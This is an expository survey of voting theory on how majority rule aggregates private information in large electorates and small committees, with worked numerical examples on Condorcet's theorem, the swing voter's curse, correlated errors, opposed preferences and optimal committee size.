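# Information aggregation by majority vote in small committees and large electorates, and the effect of vote delegation

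## The voting problem and three meanings of an efficient outcome

Information aggregation by voting is the process by which a group turns evidence scattered among its members into a single decision. Jurors who noticed different things at a trial do this when they vote, as do directors weighing a takeover and citizens in a referendum. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study how often voting leads to the right choice. The subject goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. He argued in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows without limit. Much of the later theory also concerns very large electorates, but juries, boards and expert panels are small and cannot add enough members for individual errors to cancel out. One proposal for such groups,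 liquid democracy, lets members delegate their votes to someone better informed.

### The model

*Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard set-up to study liquid democracy. N members choose between two options, A and B. The world is in one of two states, a or b. Option A is correct in state a and option B in state b, but the members do not know which state they are in. For example, a hospital committee might be choosing between a new drug (A) and the old one (B), where state a means that the new drug works better. All members start with the same prior odds on the two states, which are even unless an example gives others.

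Each member then receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to a or to b. The signal's precision, q, is the probability that it points to the true state. Precision ranges from 0.5, where the signal is worthless, to 1, where it is certain, and is the same in both states. If the two states are equally likely beforehand, a member with precision q who sees signal a should believe in state a with probability q. Several signals are easier to combine using odds, because each signal multiplies the odds on the state it points to by q/(1 − q). That factor is 1.5 for a precision of 0.6 and 4 for a precision of 0.8. Two signals of equal precision that point in opposite directions cancel.

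Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the signals are independent given the state, meaning that once the state is fixed, one member's error carries no information about another's. This is a strong assumption. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots do not guarantee independence, because voters who never influence one another may still have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. The basic model leaves out such common causes.

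After seeing their signals, the members vote. Under direct voting, each member casts one vote or abstains, the option with more votes wins, and a fair coin breaks ties.

### What voters want and when a vote matters

A truth-seeking voter wants the option that matches the state, like a physician on the hospital committee who wants whichever drug works better. A partisan wants the same option whatever the state, like a member who owns shares in the new drug's maker. Truth-seeking voters can differ in precision, which is highest for experts, lower but still above 0.5 for nonexperts, and exactly 0.5 for uninformed voters. Precision is irrelevant for partisans because no evidence would change their votes. Partisans on opposite sides offset each other, but a surplus on one side can decide the result in advance. For example, option B cannot win in a committee of five with three partisans of A.

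Sincere voting means voting for the option that is best on one's own evidence alone. With even prior odds, that is the option the voter's signal favours, but uneven prior odds can outweigh the signal. If the prior odds are nine to one in favour of A, a b signal of precision 0.6 only lowers them to six to one. A sincere voter therefore chooses A after either signal, and the vote doesn't reveal which signal the voter received.

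Condorcet's argument assumes that people vote sincerely. Whether a truth-seeking voter has reason to do so depends on when the vote affects the result. A voter is pivotal if his or her vote changes the result, given how the others vote. In a committee of three where everyone votes, a member is pivotal only when the other two disagree. A voter who cares only about the result can therefore ignore all other situations and ask what is likely to be true when he or she is pivotal.

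A strategic voter may do best to vote against her own signal. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example with three jurors whose signals are each correct with probability 0.8, and who want to convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 0.7. Suppose conviction requires all three votes, one juror's signal points to innocence, and the other two vote sincerely. Her vote matters only if both of the others vote to convict, which means both saw signals of guilt. One of those signals cancels her own, and the other leaves the probability of guilt at 0.8. That is above her threshold, so she should vote to convict. Under majority rule, her vote matters only when the other two split. Their signals then cancel, so she should follow her own.

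Economists express this difference using the Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a plan for what to do after each possible signal, and a set of strategies, one for each member, is a Nash equilibrium if no member can do better by changing only their own. In the jury example, sincere voting by all three members is an equilibrium under majority rule but not under unanimity. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) brought the problem to wide attention by showing that sincere voting by everyone can fail to be an equilibrium even when they all want the better option to win.

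Differences in knowledge give voters another reason not to vote sincerely. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995) gives an example in which voters choose between the status quo and a reform whose cost is probably too high, with prior odds of nine to one in favor of the status quo. At least one voter knows the true cost, and the rest are uninformed. If all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, an uninformed vote can be pivotal only when an informed voter has voted for the reform, which happens only if the reform is right. Each uninformed voter would therefore do better to vote for the reform. But if they all did so, the same reasoning would lead each of them to vote for the status quo. Uninformed voters can avoid this problem by abstaining, which leaves the decision to the informed.

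A voting pattern can be an equilibrium and still produce poor decisions. If all three members of a committee vote for A whatever their signals, nobody is pivotal, so nobody can gain by switching. This pattern is a Nash equilibrium, but its decision is right half the time. Dhillon and colleagues narrow the set of equilibria by excluding dominated strategies, which are never better and sometimes worse than some other strategy. Many equilibria usually remain, and their quality can vary considerably.

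### Three standards of efficiency

Writers on voting may mean different things when they call an outcome efficient or say that an election aggregates information. The most demanding standard is the full-information outcome, the result that would follow if everyone knew the state. In their paper on the swing voter's curse, Feddersen and Pesendorfer say that an election fully aggregates information if it produces this outcome, and they prove that the probability of this approaches one as the electorate grows.

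The full-information outcome need not be the correct option. In a committee of seven with five partisans of A and two truth-seeking members, A wins under full information even in state b, because the partisans want it regardless of the state. Dhillon and colleagues therefore distinguish the probability that the correct option wins from the probability that the winner is the option a majority would prefer if they knew the state. They also show that the first measure is enough for comparing equilibria, because an equilibrium that selects the correct option more often than another also selects the majority's preferred option more often. If one camp of partisans is too strong for the truth-seeking voters to affect the result, all the equilibria studied give the same winner. In all other cases, the correct option is also the one the majority would prefer.

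A second, less demanding standard is the pooled-information decision, which is the best decision someone could make if they saw every member's signal and shared the goal of matching the state. Economists call it the first-best. It depends on the members' combined evidence, which may be thin or misleading. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, describe a standard of this kind, under which the winner would not change if all private information were common knowledge. They use the phrase "fully aggregate information" for this standard, but in another paper they use it for a standard based on knowledge of the state.

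The two differ greatly for a small committee. Suppose three truth-seeking members each have a precision of 0.6 and vote sincerely under majority rule. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore correct 64.8% of the time and wrong in more than a third of decisions.

None of that error comes from the voting. Someone who read all three signals would find them split two to one 72% of the time. Two opposing signals would then cancel, leaving one that justifies only 60% confidence in the majority's side. In the other 28% of cases, the three signals agree and justify about 77% confidence. Overall, the best possible decision rule would choose the right drug 64.8% of the time, exactly as often as the vote does. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that, in general, simple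 majority is the optimal rule for independent voters when all are equally competent and the options are symmetric.

No voting rule could guarantee this committee the full-information outcome. The result of a vote can depend on the state only through the members' signals, even if the rule also involves chance. As long as every precision is below 1, each combination of signals can occur in both states, so whichever option a rule selects for that combination will sometimes be wrong. Discussion before the vote has the same limit unless it produces new evidence, because it only shares the existing signals. The 35.2% error rate should therefore not be counted against majority voting.

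The third standard, the best equilibrium, is the equilibrium that is most often correct under a given voting rule. For three equal members it coincides with the pooled-information decision, since sincere majority voting is an equilibrium and already reaches 64.8%. The two can differ when some members are more precise than others. Suppose a committee has one expert of precision 0.8 and four nonexperts of precision 0.6, all of whom seek the truth and know who the expert is. The expert's signal multiplies the odds by 4. Three nonexpert signals that agree multiply them by about 3.4, and four by about 5.1. Someone who saw all five signals would therefore follow the expert unless all four nonexpert signals disagreed, and would be correct 80.5% of the time.

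Direct voting gives this committee at least two equilibria. In one, everybody votes sincerely, and the majority is correct 75.2% of the time. No member gains by deviating alone, because a single vote changes the outcome only when the other four split evenly. Such a split is equally likely in either state, so the member's own signal remains the best guide. In another equilibrium, the nonexperts abstain and the expert decides alone, with 80% accuracy. A nonexpert who voted would either agree with the expert, changing nothing, or disagree and replace the expert's choice with a coin toss.

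No other pattern of single votes and abstentions beats 80%. Under majority rule, four contrary nonexperts cannot override the expert unless smaller groups of them sometimes can too, and the combined evidence of those smaller groups is weaker than the expert's. The best equilibrium therefore falls half a percentage point short of the pooled-information decision. If the members settle on sincere voting instead, the committee loses nearly another five points.

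### What changes with size

The first two standards nearly coincide in a large electorate, so it hardly matters whether a theorem refers to knowledge of the state or to knowledge of everyone's signals. When each member has precision 0.6, the law of large numbers implies that the share of correct signals settles near 60% as the electorate grows, so a person who could read all the signals would be practically certain of the state. A sincere majority is correct about 75% of the time with 11 such members and about 98% of the time with 101. With 1,001, its chance of error is below one in a billion.

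Two features of the model help to bring this about. The first is independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that if the evidence in some decision problems misleads most voters, the majority's accuracy levels off below 100% however many people vote. The second is that each option is paired with a single state. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2021) prove in *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections* that with such a pairing there is always some way of voting that leads a sufficiently large electorate to the best option. They also find many settings with more states than options in which no way of voting does so.

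A committee of five is too small to rely on the law of large numbers. In the example with the expert, the committee came within half a point of the pooled-information decision because the members wanted the same thing, they knew whose signal was the most precise, and four of them stood aside. A committee in which the experts are harder to identify, or in which some members are partisans, may have none of these advantages. This raises the question of what a committee of fixed size can achieve, and which assumptions it needs in place of the large numbers in the classic theorems.

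## What the large-electorate theorems prove and where they use size

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 applies to an odd number of voters, n, who vote sincerely, err independently and are each right with the same probability q, which is above one half. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more accurate whenever two voters join the group, and its accuracy tends to 1 as n grows. When q is 0.55, for example, the majority is right about 63% of the time with 11 voters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

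### How Condorcet's theorem works

To see why accuracy rises, suppose two voters join a group of n = 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the group splits m + 1 to m and both newcomers side with the minority. They turn a wrong decision into a right one with probability C × q^(m+2) × (1 − q)^(m+1), where C is the number of ways to choose m of the original voters. They turn a right decision into a wrong one with probability C × q^(m+1) × (1 − q)^(m+2). Corrections are therefore more likely than new mistakes by a factor of q/(1 − q), which is about 1.22 when q is 0.55. This argument applies to groups of every size, from a committee of three to a national electorate.

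The limit result follows from the law of large numbers. Correct votes exceed half the total by n(q − ½) on average, while chance typically moves the count by about √(nq(1 − q)). The average surplus grows in proportion to n and the chance variation only in proportion to √n, so the surplus eventually becomes much larger than the variation. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of exp(−2n(q − ½)²) on the probability that the majority errs, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

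At a precision of 0.55, this bound puts the error rate below 0.7% for 1,001 voters, but only below 61% for 101 and below 95% for 11. It is therefore almost useless for a committee. Halving the distance between q and one half quadruples the number of voters needed for a given accuracy. To reach 95% accuracy, a majority needs about 270 voters at a precision of 0.55 and about 6,800 at 0.51.

Dietrich and Spiekermann report that when voters differ in precision, accuracy still tends to 1 as their number grows if every voter's precision, or even just the average, stays above some fixed level greater than one half. This limit is of little use to a committee, however, and accuracy need no longer rise with size, because newcomers may know less than existing members. For example, if two voters with precision 0.55 join a lone voter with precision 0.8 and all three count equally, accuracy falls from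 80% to about 70%.

Even the condition on the average can fail. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, supposes that each voter's probability of being right is drawn independently from a distribution centred on one half, so some voters may be wrong more often than right. The majority's accuracy then almost surely fails to tend to 1, because the voters' combined advantage over coin tosses grows no faster than the chance variation in their votes. Applying Condorcet's result therefore requires evidence that voters are better than chance on average.

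Romaniega Sancho also discusses the "miracle of aggregation", in which most voters toss a coin and a fixed fraction know the truth. The coin tosses only roughly cancel, so the informed voters reliably decide the outcome only when their lead is large compared with the remaining imbalance. If 1% of a million voters are informed, they contribute a lead of 10,000 votes, against a typical chance imbalance of 1,000. With 10,000 voters, the lead and the imbalance are both about 100, and the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 100 voters, only one is informed and the other 99 toss coins, so accuracy is only 54%. If those 99 abstained, accuracy would be 100%.

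### The swing voter's curse

In the full model behind the swing voter's curse, Feddersen and Pesendorfer choose the size of the electorate at random, so nobody knows the turnout in advance. Chance also determines whether each person is a partisan of A, a partisan of B or a truth-seeking voter, and which people learn the state with certainty. The rest know only the prior odds. People know how likely each type is but cannot observe anyone else's type or information.

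Uncertain turnout simplifies the analysis because it gives every voter some chance of being pivotal. Partisans therefore always vote for their own option, and informed truth-seeking voters always vote for the correct one. The analysis then only has to work out how uninformed truth-seeking voters behave.

If such a voter sees no advantage in voting for A over B, abstaining is strictly better than voting, even though voting is free. A vote for an option that trails by one creates a tie. In either state, the informed truth-seeking voters all support the correct option, so the wrong option is more likely to trail by one. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to bring the wrong option into a tie than the right one. This result doesn't need a large electorate, since the proof covers cases with as few as two other potential voters. Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe the behaviour as an incentive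 to "delegate their vote via abstention", although an abstention, unlike a transferred vote, adds no weight to any particular person's choice.

Partisans complicate the uninformed voters' choice. In the paper's numerical example, 36% of the electorate are partisans of A, 28% are partisans of B, and the other 36% seek the truth. One in ten truth-seekers is informed. If all the uninformed abstained, A would lead by 11.6 percentage points in state a and by 4.4 points in state b. A tie would then be more likely in state b, where the race is closer, so an uninformed voter who considered only ties would want to vote for B. But if all the uninformed voted for B, B would lead in both states, and a tie would be more likely in state a, where its lead would be smaller.

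In a large electorate, about a quarter of the uninformed vote for B, which is enough to cancel A's eight-point partisan advantage. The rest of the uninformed, about 24% of the whole electorate, abstain. The informed truth-seeking voters, only 3.6% of the electorate, then decide the result. If the uninformed are too few to cancel the partisan advantage, they all vote against the larger partisan camp.

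This argument depends on size in two places. The first is the evidence that a voter can draw from a tie. If all the uninformed abstain in the example, a tie among ten other potential voters multiplies the odds on state b by only about 1.09. Among 100 the factor is about 2.4, and among 1,000 it is more than 5,000. In a large electorate, this evidence outweighs the prior odds, so the description of equilibrium behaviour does not include them. In a committee, the prior odds can still outweigh the evidence. If they favour state a by nine to one, a tie among ten others gives an uninformed member almost no reason to vote for B.

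The other is the final step, in which the informed voters' lead must outgrow chance imbalances. The partisan advantage cancels only on average, because the numbers of partisans and of uninformed voters who turn out vary from election to election. With the equilibrium proportions from the example, the informed lead is 3.6% of the number of potential voters, while the typical imbalance is about 0.87 times the square root of that number. The correct option would win about 66% of the time with 100 potential voters, 90% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's proof that the election matches the full-information outcome uses the law of large numbers for this step. The proof covers every case except the one in which partisan advantage exactly equals the share of truth-seeking voters.

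A committee may not need this step, which relies on large numbers, if its members know one another's roles. Suppose it has two partisans of A, one partisan of B, one informed truth-seeking member and one uninformed one. If the uninformed member votes for B, that vote exactly offsets A's partisan advantage, and the informed member decides the outcome.

A large electorate is also not enough without the strategic behaviour. Suppose partisan support is even, few voters are informed, and the uninformed all vote for the option favoured by the prior odds. By the law of large numbers, that option will almost always win in a large electorate, whatever the state. With prior odds of nine to one, the election picks the wrong option 10% of the time, and adding voters does not help.

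McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, drops the simplification that people either know the state or know nothing, and lets the quality of their private signals vary continuously. Some citizens still ignore their own signals and abstain, deferring to others with better ones.

### Noisy signals and differing preferences

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 theorem, every voter receives a noisy signal, and voters can differ in how strongly they prefer one option to the other. The theorem assumes that preferences are drawn independently from a known distribution, that signals are independent given the state, and that evidence moves everyone in the same direction. For example, news that a reform costs less than expected may win over some opponents but will not drive away supporters. Under these conditions, the option that wins a large election in equilibrium is the one that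 would win if all private information were common knowledge.

This happens even though, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer also prove, the fraction of voters whose choice depends on their signal shrinks to zero. The number of such voters can still grow. If the fraction fell from 10% of 10,000 voters to 1% of 100 million, the number voting on their signals would rise from 1,000 to a million, while the typical chance imbalance would rise only from about 100 to about 10,000. A committee has too few members to make up for a falling fraction in this way, so if nine out of ten ignore their signals, most of its evidence is lost.

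Voters in this model also adjust to the voting rule, so a candidate's equilibrium vote share is very close to the percentage needed to win. A close result can therefore be strong evidence about the state if the distribution of preferences is known. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that full-information equivalence generally fails when that distribution is uncertain. A close result might then reflect an unusual mix of preferences instead of the state. Members of a small committee face a similar difficulty when they do not know one another's aims.

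Aggregation can also fail because of where voters get their information. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) starts from a setting in which large elections aggregate information, then adds an interested party who gives voters more information. In at least one equilibrium, this persuader can obtain any chosen outcome in each state of the world, without detailed knowledge of voters' preferences or private signals. The result concerns large elections, where pivotal voters can infer much more from a close race than committee members can.

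The theorem also needs a simple relation between evidence and the right choice. Barelli and colleagues state the general requirement as a "linear refinement condition". For example, suppose a voter sees signal a with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on which of three states holds. A is the right choice in the two outer states and B in the middle one. Each person's vote depends only on their own signal, so the expected vote share for A in the middle state is halfway between its shares in the outer states. If A has a majority in both outer states, it must also have one in the middle. Someone who could read all the signals in a large electorate could easily identify the state, but no way of casting single votes yields the right choice in all three. Enlarging the group doesn't help, because the expected vote shares are related in the same way at any size.

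### Shared causes of error

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority vote among 100,000 people who are each right with probability 0.51 would be correct with probability 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) regard this result as a reason to doubt the assumptions, especially that voters' judgments are independent. In their example, a government asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never talk to one another, but their judgments are not independent because they read the same misleading bank balance sheets and use the same theories.

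Dietrich and Spiekermann's remedy is to treat errors as independent only once the whole decision problem is fixed, including the shared evidence and other common influences. A voter's precision then depends on the problem. It is above one half for easy problems and below one half for difficult ones, where the evidence misleads most people. This makes independence more plausible, but it makes the assumption that voters are better than chance less plausible, because nobody is better than chance on every problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that, for any amount x, a precision of 0.5 + x is at least as likely as one of 0.5 − x.

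Under these assumptions, the majority still becomes more accurate as the group grows, but its accuracy approaches a limit equal to the probability that the problem is easy plus half the probability that it is borderline. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the limit is 80%. Adding voters cannot raise this limit, but education or discussion might, if it turned difficult problems into easy ones.

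Dependence between votes puts the same ceiling on small committees, but it lowers their accuracy less than that of large electorates, because small committees would be further from certainty even if their votes were independent. If each voter's precision is 0.7 on the easy 80% of problems and 0.3 on the others, the average is 0.62. A committee of three such voters is right 67% of the time, against 68% for three fully independent voters with precision 0.62. For 11 voters the figures are 75% and 80%, and for a very large electorate they are 80% and, by Condorcet's theorem, almost 100%.

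If competence is not more often high than low, a larger group can even do worse than a smaller one. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half the problems are easy, and each voter is right with probability 0.99, while the other half are slightly misleading, and that probability is 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, and so is a committee of three. An electorate of 10,001 is right only about 51% of the time, because it almost always fails on the misleading problems, which a small group still often gets right by chance.

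### Opposed preferences

Partisans do not prevent information aggregation in the theorems above, because evidence never changes their votes. A more serious problem arises when the same evidence pushes voters in opposite directions. *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2013) identifies a condition that rules this problem out. The condition is that, when news about the state arrives, a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch towards one option than towards the other. If it fails, some equilibria of large elections can produce the wrong result.

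Such opposition can arise from ordinary political disagreement. In Bhattacharya (2021), *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, the positions of the two options on a left–right line depend on the state. If one option is to the left of the other in both states, everyone who changes their mind on learning the state moves toward the same option. But if a reform could be to the left or the right of the status quo, evidence that it is to the left will make it more attractive to left-wing voters and less attractive to right-wing voters.

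*The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) shows that the alternative most voters would prefer if they knew the state can lose. It adds contrarians, who want B in state a and A in state b, to the model of the swing voter's curse. In one example, 30% of voters are partisans of A, 1% are partisans of B, 35% seek the truth and 34% are contrarians. Ten percent of the truth-seeking voters and contrarians know the state, and the others know only that state a is more likely. In state b, A's partisans and the contrarians, who make up 64% of the electorate, would prefer A, yet in one equilibrium B wins with 50.07% of the vote.

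In this equilibrium, all the uninformed contrarians vote for B, which is what they want in state a but not in state b. About 5% of the uninformed truth-seeking voters vote for A and the rest abstain, which makes a tie almost equally likely in either state. Knowing that their votes are pivotal therefore gives the contrarians no reason to change them. The other votes balance out, so the informed truth-seeking voters, who outnumber the informed contrarians by 0.1% of the electorate, decide the outcome.

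Across all possible proportions, Kim and Fey find that a majority of up to two thirds can lose in this way. The failure occurs only in the less likely state, and only when partisan support is lopsided and few voters are informed. In the example, it disappears once more than about 15% of the truth-seeking voters and contrarians are informed. The failure also depends partly on which equilibrium the voters reach, since even at 10% the same electorate has another equilibrium in which the majority wins.

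Committees can contain members with opposed aims, but this near-certain defeat of the majority depends on the electorate being large. For a lead of 0.1% to produce victory 95% of the time, the electorate would need about two million voters. In a group of ten with the same voting pattern, the result would be close to a coin toss, which would still be a poor outcome for a majority of 64%.

### Voters who act in groups

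In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only their own vote. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, show how this condition can mislead in a large electorate. In their example, landlords want to accept a housing tax only if it will raise rents. Each landlord's probability of receiving a signal that rents will rise is 0.9 if they will and 0.4 if they won't. If everyone votes on their signal, about 90% accept the tax when rents will rise and about 40% when they won't, so a large electorate almost always decides correctly. But a single vote matters only when the others tie, and a tie is much more likely when rents won't rise. A landlord who considers only ties should therefore always vote to reject, so voting on one's signal is not an equilibrium.

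The same problem appears in a committee of three with even prior odds. If the other two members split, the odds are 2.7 to one that rents will not rise. A signal that rents will rise divides those odds by only 2.25, so the third member should still vote to reject. In a large electorate, ignoring this reasoning makes almost no difference because ties almost never happen. In the committee, the other two split 18% of the time when rents will rise and 48% of the time when they will not.

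Deng and colleagues therefore use a different test, which is whether any group of voters could gain more than a negligible amount by changing their votes together. No group can do so in a large electorate when all the landlords vote according to their signals. If they all accept the tax regardless of their signals, no individual can change the result, but the landlords as a group would gain by switching to voting according to their signals.

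When two camps want opposite outcomes, voters who coordinate in groups make the majority's preferred outcome much harder to reach. Suppose signals have precision q in both states, and the majority camp makes up a fraction α of a large electorate. If its members vote on their signals, their preferred option gets about αq of the vote. The minority can all vote for the other option, so the majority can count on winning only if αq exceeds one half. This means α must exceed 1/(2q), which is 83% for a precision of 0.6 and 62.5% for 0.8. Below this threshold, no voting pattern under majority rule is stable against groups of every size. Deng and colleagues design another mechanism that can lower the threshold in some cases, but they also prove that, under mild assumptions, no mechanism succeeds if the camps are too close in size.

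These results allow whole camps to coordinate, whereas *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of the groups that can act together. Even if the majority is only slightly larger than the minority, a large electorate has a stable voting pattern that produces the outcome the majority prefers, as long as no coordinating group exceeds a certain fraction of the voters. When signals have the same precision q in both states, this fraction approaches (2q − 1)/4 as the camps become equal in size, which is 5% for q = 0.6 and 15% for q = 0.8.

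The exact thresholds apply only to large electorates, and the protection they describe comes from the difficulty of organising many people. A group with 5% of a nation's voters is a large political organisation, whereas a single member of a five-person committee has 20% of the votes, and the members can easily coordinate.

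## Majority voting in a committee of a few members

A short sum gives the exact accuracy of a small committee. Suppose an odd number n of members vote sincerely and independently, each with precision q. The majority's accuracy is the sum of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k) over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which members cast them.

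The argument for why two more members help also gives the exact size of the gain, as Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, show. Going from 2m + 1 to 2m + 3 members adds

C(2m + 1, m + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(m + 1) × (2q − 1).

For a precision of 0.6, the results are as follows.

| Members | Accuracy of the majority | Gain from the last two members |
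|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | – |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.028 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.023 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.020 |

The first extra pair of members raises accuracy by almost five percentage points, and the fifth raises it by two. A committee of 11 is wrong in a quarter of its decisions. Raising everyone's precision from 0.6 to 0.65 improves a committee of three more than adding four members would, bringing its accuracy to 71.8%.

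The gain from adding two members to a committee depends on the members' precision. Adding two colleagues to a lone decision-maker of equal precision helps most when that precision is about 0.79, where the gain is still less than ten percentage points. At 0.51, the gain is half a point. At 0.8, the first three pairs add 9.6, 4.6 and 2.5 points, so a committee of five is right 94% of the time.

Adding one member to an odd-sized committee of equally competent members does not make its decisions more accurate. In a committee of three, a fourth member can affect the outcome only by turning a two-to-one split into a tie, and the coin toss that follows is as likely to change a right decision to a wrong one as the reverse.

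### Equal votes for unequal members

Berend and Sapir note that Condorcet's statement includes, besides the limit result, the claim that a majority is more likely to be right than any of its members. This claim can fail when members differ in competence. Suppose a committee has one expert of precision 0.8 and two nonexperts of precision 0.6 each. The nonexperts win when they both disagree with the expert. They correct the expert's mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 but overrule a correct expert with probability 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128. The majority is therefore right 74.4% of the time, 5.6 percentage points less than the expert alone.

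Adding more nonexperts restores the lost accuracy slowly. With ten nonexperts and the expert, the majority is right 79.4% of the time, and it takes twelve nonexperts, for a committee of 13, to be more accurate than the expert alone. The two original nonexperts could instead avoid the loss by abstaining, provided they know who the expert is.

In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman (1984) prove a weaker guarantee, that the majority is at least as accurate as the average member if no member is worse than a coin toss. The average precision in the example is 66.7%, so voting beats letting a randomly chosen member decide. Three members who all had that average precision would be right slightly less often than this committee, 74.1% of the time, so the spread in ability is not itself harmful. The committee is less accurate than its expert because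 it gives the expert's vote no more weight than the others.

A newcomer who is more accurate than the group's average member can still make the majority less accurate. Feld and Grofman describe a group in which two members are always right and a third tosses a coin, so the majority is always right. The members' average accuracy is 83%. Adding a newcomer who is right 90% of the time lowers the majority's accuracy to 97.5%, because the vote is now tied when the newcomer and the coin-tosser are both wrong, and ties are broken at random. If nobody is worse than chance, a newcomer who is more accurate than the existing majority always helps.

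Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?* gives a simple sufficient test for whether adding two members improves the majority. A signal of precision q multiplies the odds by a factor of q/(1 − q). Two newcomers improve the majority if the product of their factors exceeds the factor of the best existing member. Newcomers with precisions 0.6 and 0.65 pass the test in a group whose members all have precision 0.7, since 1.5 × 1.86 is about 2.8 and the existing members' factor is 2.3. They help even though each is worse than every existing member. Two nonexperts of precision 0.6 fail the test against an expert of precision 0.8, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 is less than 4.

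A committee that recruits the best candidates first may have a reason to stop recruiting, because adding weaker members can make its majority less accurate. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, call this the quality-versus-quantity dilemma. If five candidates have probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 of being right, the best one alone is right 80% of the time, a majority of the best three 82.6% and a majority of all five 81.3%. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review this literature and note that such a decline can be temporary, because the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows if average competence stays above one half.

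A large electorate usually loses little accuracy by ignoring who knows more. With one expert of precision 0.8 among nonexperts of precision 0.6, equal votes are less accurate than the best possible use of everyone's signals by 5.6 percentage points in a committee of three, 3.9 points in one of 11 and only about 0.2 points in a group of 101. Two mistaken nonexperts can outvote the expert in the committee of three, but in the group of 101 the nonexperts' errors mostly cancel, so the vote is nearly always right without giving the expert extra weight.

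A larger group also needs less competence from its members. According to *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024), the majority in a growing electorate can still become almost certain to be right even if average precision falls towards one half, so long as its distance from one half shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With an average precision of 0.52, the majority in a group of 10,001 is almost certain to be right, while the majority in a group of nine is right 55% of the time.

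### When evidence takes effort

So far each member's precision has been fixed, but it can depend on how much time the member spends, since a juror has to follow the trial and a director has to read the accounts. Arrhenius and Markström suppose a committee has a fixed budget of working time, and a member's precision starts at one half and rises in proportion to the time spent. If the whole budget would bring one person to 0.8, splitting it equally among three people brings each only to 0.6, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. The three can do better than the single member only if each learns more than twice as fast. Arrhenius and Markström think this is possible when members teach one another, as a geologist and a railway engineer might while planning a bridge.

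Members who choose their own effort are also tempted to free-ride, which means relying on the others' study instead of doing their own. Everyone benefits from a good decision, but each member alone bears the burden of his or her own study, and that study affects the result only when the member is pivotal.

*Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) gives a model for measuring this effect. A right decision is worth 1 to each person and a wrong one 0. A member can raise his or her precision from ½ to ½ + x at a cost of c(x). In one example, c(x) = 3x³ + 2x², so certainty costs 0.875. A person deciding alone studies until the marginal cost of precision equals its marginal benefit, at a precision of about 0.68. In an unpaid committee of three, each member is pivotal only about half the time and so stops at about 0.60, and the majority is right 65% of the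 time. If 101 people all vote, each stops at about 0.52 and the majority is right 64% of the time. In this example, accuracy therefore falls slightly as the group grows.

### How much an oversized committee loses

Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, ask how large a committee should be under these conditions. In their model, a population of N people with the same aims appoints k of them, and each appointee decides whether to buy one signal at a fixed price. The committee then pools its signals and makes the best decision they allow. It doesn't vote, so it loses no information in combining the signals, and its size matters only through the number of signals bought.

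Each additional signal is worth less than the one before. A member buys a signal if its value to that member exceeds its price, so there is a largest committee in which everyone buys. Koriyama and Szentes call its size k^P. Up to that size, adding members makes the population better off, counting both the quality of the decision and the cost of the signals. In larger committees, not everyone will always buy. In many of the resulting equilibria, several members buy only with some probability, so the committee may by chance end up with too few signals.

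The optimal size, k\*, is either k^P or k^P + 1, however large the population is. In one example, 100 people make a decision, and each loses 0.7 or 0.3 from an error, depending on the state. A signal costs 0.0001, and signals follow a normal distribution centred on +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Here k^P is 11 and k\* is 12. Someone who counted the benefit to all 100 people would buy about 20 signals, but the person who pays for the twelfth gains less from it than its price.

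Their main theorem shows that choosing too large a committee does limited harm. Every equilibrium in a committee larger than k\* leaves the population better off than a committee of k\* − 2 would. In the example, any committee of 13 to 100 members therefore does better than one of ten. The harm is small partly because ten such signals already lead to the wrong decision in fewer than one in a thousand cases. Koriyama and Szentes conclude that when the quality of the available evidence is unclear, it may be wise to err on the side of a large committee.

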